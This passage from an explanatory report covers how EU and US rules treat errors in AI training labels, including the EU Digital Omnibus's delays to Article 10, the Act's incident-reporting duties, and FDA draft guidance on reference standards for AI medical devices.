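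Defenders can reply that a fixed error rate would be worse, because it would count a mislabelled van the same as a missed pedestrian, and a developer could meet it by correcting the easy labels. Judging the data by the system's purpose lets a regulator concentrate on the errors that could hurt someone. This is a good argument against a single number, but developers still need to know what regulators will accept for each kind of system, and the technical standards that are supposed to provide that detail are late.

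Partly for that reason, lawmakers postponed the rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It kept the "free of errors" standard but delayed the requirements for the uses in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The requirements for AI in regulated products now apply from 2 August 2028. As of December 2026, Article 10 therefore does not yet bind developers.

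If a system is put on the market before the relevant date, the requirements apply only once the developer significantly changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Omnibus does not specify whether retraining a model on corrected labels counts as a significant change. If retraining does count, some companies will have a reason not to correct bad labels.

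The Omnibus also makes it easier to look for errors that affect one group more than another. A developer can't check whether annotators overlooked a disease more often in one ethnic group without knowing patients' ethnicity, which EU law protects as sensitive data. The European Union already allowed developers of high-risk systems to use such data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions. It has now extended this permission to organisations that use those systems and to developers of other AI, especially where a system's output influences its future input, as in predictive policing. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the data's retention period ends. Deletion protects privacy but may prevent later investigators from repeating the comparison.

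Under another change, if a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original developer must tell that company about the system's known limitations and failure modes, unless the developer had clearly ruled out such a use. An FMEA would be a suitable document to share.

### Reporting incidents

Article 73 of the Act requires developers to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of fundamental rights. They must report as soon as they establish that the AI system caused, or probably caused, the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The deadline is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. For medical devices, which have their own reporting rules, the Act's duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights.

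After reporting, the developer must investigate and correct the problem. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for causes, which should help preserve the faulty model for investigators. But a developer can report an incident on time without knowing that labels were involved, because establishing that may take months. These duties also apply only to high-risk systems, so in practice they depend on the classification rules that take effect in 2027 and 2028.

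### Reference labels for medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell AI medical devices in the United States. It pays particular attention to the reference standard, meaning the labels a company treats as correct when it tests a device.

In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommends that companies explain how they established the reference standard and how uncertain it is. If clinicians supplied the labels, the company should describe their expertise, the instructions they received, how it settled disagreements, and how much their answers varied. It should also keep the test data independent of the training data. These are recommendations, so a company may use another approach that it can justify.

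In the wrist X-ray example, the request for instructions could have exposed the fault before the program reached a hospital, but the figures on how much the annotators' answers varied probably would not have.
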